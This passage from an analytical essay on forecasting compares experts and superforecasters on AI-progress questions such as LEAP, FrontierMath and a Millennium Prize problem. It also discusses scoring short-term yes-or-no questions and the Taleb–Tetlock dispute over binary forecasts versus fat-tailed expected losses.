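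That explanation fits the data, but six outcomes can't establish it. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, and knowledge may improve forecasts more in one field than in the other, as Leech and Yagudin guessed about machine learning. To tell expertise from enthusiasm, researchers would need AI questions on which progress was slower than expected. If the AI experts had given lower probabilities than superforecasters to breakthroughs that didn't happen, that would suggest expertise.

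### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute has surveyed since June 2025, should eventually supply such questions. It puts the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. In the first three rounds, the experts mostly agreed with the superforecasters, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

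Superforecasters aren't always more cautious than experts, however. Their median forecast was that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45 percent of 2040 sales of recently approved US drugs, while the experts' median was 25 percent. In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, superforecasters expected that by 2028 AI would manage software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 percent success. The experts expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also compares people's answers with those they gave nine months earlier. Superforecasters had started with a lower average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, and they raised it by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

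Early results are available for some of the panel's forecasts. In the eighth round, experts predicted that the longest task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026 would take a person 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to both groups' forecasts.

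Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts, from LEAP and elsewhere, and concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while experts underestimated it less. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

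Todd is a member of the panel and had argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the conclusion fits his earlier view. In October 2026, it was also too early to tell which forecasts for the end of the year were too high, while any that AI had already passed were known to be too low. An early count therefore picks up more underestimates than overestimates. The FrontierMath forecasts were still plainly too low, but this bias is a reason to wait before ranking the groups on the full set of questions.

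### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median answers were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, and that the other two groups gave similar figures. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The solution is a computer-checked proof, found by the company's AI, that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up".

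The panelists with low forecasts had relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years, or about 4 percent a year for all seven problems together, with or without AI. Those with high forecasts often cited a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving Navier–Stokes with a team of mathematicians. The report had the right problem, but a different company solved it first.

The forecasts' scores may depend on when the prize is awarded rather than when the problem is solved. Many forecasters who gave low probabilities noted that the Clay institute can't award a prize until at least two years after a solution is published, which here means autumn 2028 or later. If the question depends on the prize, the answer for 2027 will be no and the answer for 2030 may be yes. A forecaster who gave 1 percent for 2027 because of that rule would then outscore one who gave a higher probability because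 they expected the proof.

This is one event under any reading, and someone who gives each of ten such events a 10 percent chance should expect one of them to happen. It also can't show which group forecasts better, because the groups gave similar answers. The panel's experts were not specialists in the equations. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians who do specialize in them had been shifting since 2013 toward the view that such a blowup might be possible.

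The choice of experts affected the forecast much more than the choice between experts and superforecasters. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Less than a year later, LEAP's experts thought it more likely than not by 2040. The two surveys worded the question differently, though, and LEAP's version also counted solutions that AI had substantially helped with.

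## How far do results on short-term yes-or-no questions carry over?

Researchers can score a forecast only once they know the outcome. Nearly all the evidence on superforecasters therefore comes from questions that resolved within about three years, and much of it from yes-or-no questions. Governments and companies also have to prepare for events that are rarer or further off, and the damage often depends on how big an event is as well as on whether it happens.

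### How IARPA chose its questions

According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), IARPA wanted questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. A question could be too hard, such as whether the S&P 500 will rise or fall tomorrow, which almost nobody can predict better than chance, or too easy, such as whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow, which almost everyone would get right. The question writers asked only about events they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. The answers also had to be known soon, so that forecasters would get quick feedback.

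Questions that resolve quickly matter because it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. *Who has the best probabilities?*, a 2025 paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, states that the variance luck adds to an average score is inversely proportional to the number of questions. Suppose every event has a true chance of 30 percent, and one forecaster always says 30 percent while another always says 40. The better forecaster leads by an average of only 0.01 per question on the ordinary Brier scale, but luck gives the gap on a single question a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. The Good Judgment Project had more than 400 over four years, which would have been impossible if each had taken a decade to resolve.

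Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If a tournament asks 100 unrelated questions about events that each have a one in 1,000 chance, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them happens. A forecaster who answered zero every time would then get a perfect score and beat someone who gave the correct probability. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for such questions. If the event happens, that rule penalizes a forecast of one in a million twice as heavily as a forecast of one in 1,000, whereas the Brier score treats the two almost alike. But if none of the 100 events happens, the results provide little evidence of who forecasts better under any scoring rule.

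The 10-to-90 range was thus a sensible choice for finding good forecasters. It may have been less fair to experts, for much the same reason that Caplan gave in criticizing Tetlock's 2005 study. Well-informed question writers would drop a question if specialists knew that the event almost certainly wouldn't happen, even though an intelligent outsider might put it at 30 percent. Nobody has reported how many questions were dropped for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

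### Long horizons and questions without answers

According to Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock's 2005 book showed that accurate long-term political forecasting is close to impossible. His later research concentrated on the near term. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, reported that superforecasters could assign probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters could 80 days ahead. This is a large advantage, but it covers little more than a year.

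Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", meaning risks to the survival of humanity. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and the ones that resolve quickly may have little to do with the long-run danger. They still think short-range forecasters could help by tracking early warning signs and prompting small policy changes in time. This works only if the events they track are precursors of the catastrophe, which a forecasting record can't establish.

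Some questions never get an answer, such as how many people would have died if a government had not imposed a mask mandate. Asking forecasters to predict deaths if a mandate passes and if it doesn't can mislead, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are already rising. A forecaster could believe that masks save lives and still correctly predict more deaths in the places that require them.

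In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested a way to score forecasts without waiting for outcomes. They divided accurate forecasters into separate groups and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to look for the true answer. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. The researchers then had superforecasters rank 13 US policies by their effect on Covid-19 deaths. The method encourages effort, but two groups that share a mistaken belief can still predict each other's medians accurately.

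A later paper, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), focuses on the questions instead of the scoring. The researchers asked experts to build simple networks of short-run questions whose answers should help answer a larger one, and tested the process on the debate about AI risk.

The XPT allowed a more direct check because its participants answered both short-run and long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

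Short-run skill may still help with long-run forecasts despite this result. Nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, so the researchers could only check whether accurate forecasters tended to share a view, and they found no such tendency. Luck also affects scores based on only 38 questions, which makes any real correlation look weaker. But the result weakens the popular argument that superforecasters' records make their lower estimates of existential risk more trustworthy than the experts' higher ones. The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

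### Binary and vanilla exposures

A different objection applies even to events in the near future. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, developed it partly with Tetlock. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes "binary" predictions and bets, which have a yes-or-no payoff, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the outcome. "Vanilla" comes from finance, where a vanilla option is the ordinary kind that pays more the further the price moves.

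An election is binary because a candidate either wins or loses. Company profits and war deaths are "vanilla", meaning they can take a wide range of values. In a passage republished by the investment site Hedge Fund Alpha, Taleb and Tetlock point out that a few observers before 1914 saw that the great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill about twenty million people. Someone who had put the chance of war at 90 percent would have earned an excellent Brier score and could still have been completely unprepared for the number of deaths.

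A person can even be right about which outcome is more likely and still sensibly bet against it. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. If the market has a 70 percent chance of gaining 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of losing 10 percent, the trader is right that a rise is more likely, but the bet makes sense because the expected change is a loss of 2.3 percent.

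A correct yes-or-no forecast can still lead to large losses. Taleb's undated paper *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions* describes how the bank Morgan Stanley foresaw the subprime mortgage crisis but protected itself only against a small drop, and lost billions when the crisis went much deeper. Taleb grants in the same paper that binary predictions "tend to work" over short periods with quick feedback. The worry is that people who get better at them may stop noticing their exposure to a catastrophe.

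Some real decisions depend on a binary outcome. Taleb's 2020 paper lists elections, though not their economic effects, and whether a single patient survives for a given period. For decisions like these, a good record on yes-or-no questions is directly relevant.

### What a probability leaves out

The mathematics shows when the distinction matters. Let X be the size of a loss and K a threshold, such as 100 deaths. A binary forecast gives P(X > K), the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold. The part of the expected loss that comes from events above the threshold is, in the formula used by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*:

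Expected loss above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term treats every event above the threshold as if it were exactly size K. The integral adds up the probabilities of exceeding every higher level, which accounts for the rest of the damage.

How large the integral is depends on how quickly those probabilities fall. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for fat-tailed quantities, the probability of exceeding x is P(X > K) × (K/x)^α for any x above K. The number α is the tail index, and a lower index means that extreme events are more common. The integral then equals K × P(X > K)/(α − 1) when α is above 1, so the total is α/(α − 1) times the first term. With a threshold of 100 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, the results are:

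| Tail index | Threshold × probability | Integral | Expected loss above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 or below | 5 | Infinite | Infinite |

A forecast of 5 percent is exactly right in every row. For a bell curve, the omission hardly matters. If the threshold is three standard deviations above an average of zero, the integral adds about 9 percent to the first term.

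The probability and the expected loss can also move in opposite directions. If the chance of exceeding 100 falls from 5 to 4 percent while the tail index drops from 3 to 1.1, the expected loss rises from 7.5 to 44. A forecaster who correctly reported the lower probability might make a client feel safer even though the expected loss had grown almost sixfold.

Taleb and colleagues put the tail index well below 1 for both pandemics and wars, which implies an infinite expected loss. They conclude that being good at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected loss. This goes too far, because in their own Pareto model, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss when the tail index is above 1 and held fixed. Real losses are also finite, since a war can't kill more people than are alive.

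Even with a ceiling on deaths, a binary forecast is still a poor guide to the expected toll. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a war with more than 100 deaths, and deaths can't exceed 8 billion. With a tail index of 1, the expected toll from such wars is 96 deaths. With an index of 0.5, it is about 89,000. Halving the tail index therefore multiplies the expected toll by more than 900, while doubling the probability of war only doubles it. A client who has to choose should usually prefer a better estimate of the tail to a better estimate of the probability.

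Taleb and colleagues add that fat tails make it hard to say what size of event a given probability refers to. Someone planning for a one-in-100 war needs to know how many deaths such a war involves. If the true probability of a war that size is half what the planner thought, the size with a one-in-100 chance is smaller by a factor of 2^(1/α), where α is the tail index. That factor is about 1.26 when α is 3, but 4 when α is 0.5. So a small error in a probability can barely affect a Brier score and still lead to a large error in the size of the disaster to prepare for.

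### The "masquerade" dispute

By 2019 co-authors Taleb and Tetlock were quarreling in public. In tweets that appear on Taleb's website, Tetlock challenged Taleb to publish a serious critique in a good journal and promised to answer it. In 2022 Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo published *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They called superforecasting a "masquerade" that used "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the probabilities of extreme events. They argued that these estimates should come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such events.

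Tetlock and colleagues replied that estimating those probabilities had never been the aim. IARPA had wanted better answers to short-run geopolitical questions, and it got them. They compared Taleb's complaint to dismissing a method that improves eyesight by 30 percent because people still can't spot predators miles away.

They also argued that the two programs were complementary. Anyone who warns of threats has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. In their illustration, superforecasters and regular forecasters both catch 84 percent of real threats, but superforecasters raise false alarms on 50 percent of harmless ones and regular forecasters on 67 percent. Better forecasting improves this tradeoff, while precaution means accepting more false alarms to miss fewer disasters. The illustration is hypothetical, however, and rests on rough estimates from questions in the 10-to-90 percent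 range. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of better forecasting to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how fast.

Their best argument is that choosing precautions also requires judging probabilities. A society can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, so it needs a way to tell serious threats from far-fetched ones. Without one, anybody with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had limited their precautionary advice to systemic risks and granted that some claims of risk are frivolous. Deciding which claims are frivolous takes at least a rough judgment of how likely they are.

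In their 2023 rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues repeated that decisions should depend on the whole distribution of outcomes, and asked what anyone would do differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15 to 17 percent. Tetlock and colleagues had offered a more favorable example by asking what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent.

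A simple calculation shows why the examples support different conclusions. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent all the damage from a pandemic. If the pandemic would cost $200 billion, the precaution is worth buying once the probability passes 5 percent. Raising the estimate from 1 to 10 percent would therefore change the decision, but raising it from 15 to 17 percent would not. If the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the precaution is worth buying at any probability above 0.1 percent, so the president should have acted before the warnings came. For the worst threats, the decision often depends more on the size of the loss than on a refined probability. Tetlock is right that a government needs probabilities to tell a one-in-100 threat from a one-in-a-billion one, but Taleb is also right that tournaments reward a much finer kind of accuracy, in a range where it may not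 affect the decision.

Tetlock and Taleb also disagreed about what their 2013 paper said. Tetlock and colleagues said it had recognized that the approaches were complementary. Taleb and colleagues said it claimed "the exact opposite" for fat-tailed quantities, and that this was why Taleb had refused to join IARPA's forecasting exercise. The abstract is closer to Taleb's account, since it warns that hedging vanilla exposures with binary bets "can be disastrous". Tetlock had said in the 2015 talk that the paper tried to reconcile their positions and probably failed.

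Each side asked the other for financial results as proof, and each had reason to refuse. Tetlock and colleagues asked to see the results of Taleb's investment strategies for extreme losses. Taleb and colleagues replied that judging a mathematical claim by a single trading record is unscientific. That objection is fair, but they then asked why superforecasters weren't rich, which is much the same test. Tetlock had already conceded in 2015 that the tournament hadn't shown that superforecasters could reliably beat deep, liquid markets, which IARPA hadn't asked them to do.

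### Does the objection favor experts?

The formula is the same whoever makes the forecast. An epidemiologist who estimates the chance that deaths will pass a threshold leaves out the same integral as a superforecaster. Taleb's argument therefore limits what a client can conclude from anyone's score on binary questions, but it gives no reason to think experts would have scored better.

The objection that good scores on short-term yes-or-no questions mean little outside a tournament would also weaken the evidence against experts, because it applies equally to bad scores. Tetlock and colleagues note that *The Black Swan* praised Tetlock's earlier work, which also used Brier scores, for showing how poorly political experts judged probabilities.

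Some experts may still have an advantage that yes-or-no questions don't measure. An actuary or a specialist in past epidemics might know better than a generalist how likely the most extreme outcomes are, even if both give the same probability of crossing a threshold. To test this, researchers would have to ask both groups for full probability distributions of fat-tailed quantities, then wait for enough extreme events to compare their accuracy.

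Later studies have moved partly beyond yes-or-no questions. The 2019 disease tournament divided some outcomes into several ranges, and the XPT asked for quantities such as the price of hydrogen. Neither format gave forecasters or experts a clear overall lead. But the price of hydrogen is unlikely to be a thousand times higher than expected, as the death toll of a pandemic can be. One XPT question about deadly outbreaks asked how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths there would be by 2030, so an outbreak that kills 10,001 people will count the same as one that kills ten million. Superforecasters and experts both predicted about two such emergencies.
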